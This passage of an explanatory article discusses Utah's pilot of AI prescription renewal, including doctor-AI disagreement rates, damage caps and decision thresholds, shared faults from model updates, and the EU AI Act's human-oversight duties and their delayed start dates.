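By September, both reviewing doctors had disagreed with the AI over safety concerns in 13 renewals. At most 2,317 renewals had been reviewed, so this happened in at least one in 178. These disagreements don't show that anyone was harmed, and the state had received no reports of serious incidents as of its spring update. But if the AI was wrong in all 13, using it without review would be worthwhile only if a mistake did no more than about 177 times as much harm as a correct renewal did good.

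Utah's doctors wanted to be consulted before the state's AI prescription programme began. In April, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter asking the state to halt the programme, whose five overseers were AI specialists, none of them doctors (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*). The state replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026) that the AI could not start new prescriptions. Six months later it let Nolla's system do so, this time after involving members of the board.

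Comparing average error rates also misses shared errors, like the wrong deadline that reached all 1,000 tenants. One doctor's misunderstanding of a drug affects only her own patients, but an update to a widely used model can introduce a shared fault overnight. After an update, the error-free cases behind the old version's 3/n bound are weaker evidence about the new version.

When a doctor makes a mistake, the patient knows whose licence and insurance apply. For Doctronic, the *JAMA Internal Medicine* researchers trace responsibility through the developer, a contracted doctor, the state, the pharmacy and the patient who accepted the terms of service. Those terms cap damages and require individual arbitration, though the company carries malpractice insurance and the state's agreement preserves patients' legal remedies.

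A cap on damages can lead a company to set its decision threshold too low. Suppose a company earns 1 for each correct renewal and each error costs the patient 200. If the company has to pay the full 200, it profits most by letting the AI act only when the probability of being correct is above 0.995. If its liability is capped at 20, the most profitable threshold falls to 0.952, and the patient bears the remaining 180 of each error.

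Utah's contract with Nolla deals with this more firmly. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars the company's terms of service from limiting its liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's outputs, and makes clear that the state is not endorsing the technology. But a state can't waive federal law, and the law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot doesn't settle whether the app is a medical device that needs federal review.

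### Human oversight in EU law

Under Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, providers must design systems classed as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output, override or disregard it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Apart from a special rule for some biometric identification, the Act doesn't require a person to approve each decision, so reviewing decisions afterwards could satisfy it where the risk is low enough.

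These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, delayed them when it took effect on July 27, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*. According to the National Law Review, they now start on December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include employment, education and credit assessment. They start in 2028 for high-risk AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

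Annex III includes the triage of emergency patients, so an AI system that ranks them will need human oversight from December 2027. A prescribing app like Nolla's would probably come under the later date for medical devices. An agent that buys kettles is not high-risk under the Act. A chat assistant that a tenant asks about his deadline generally isn't either, because the annex's entry on justice covers only systems that help courts and similar bodies.
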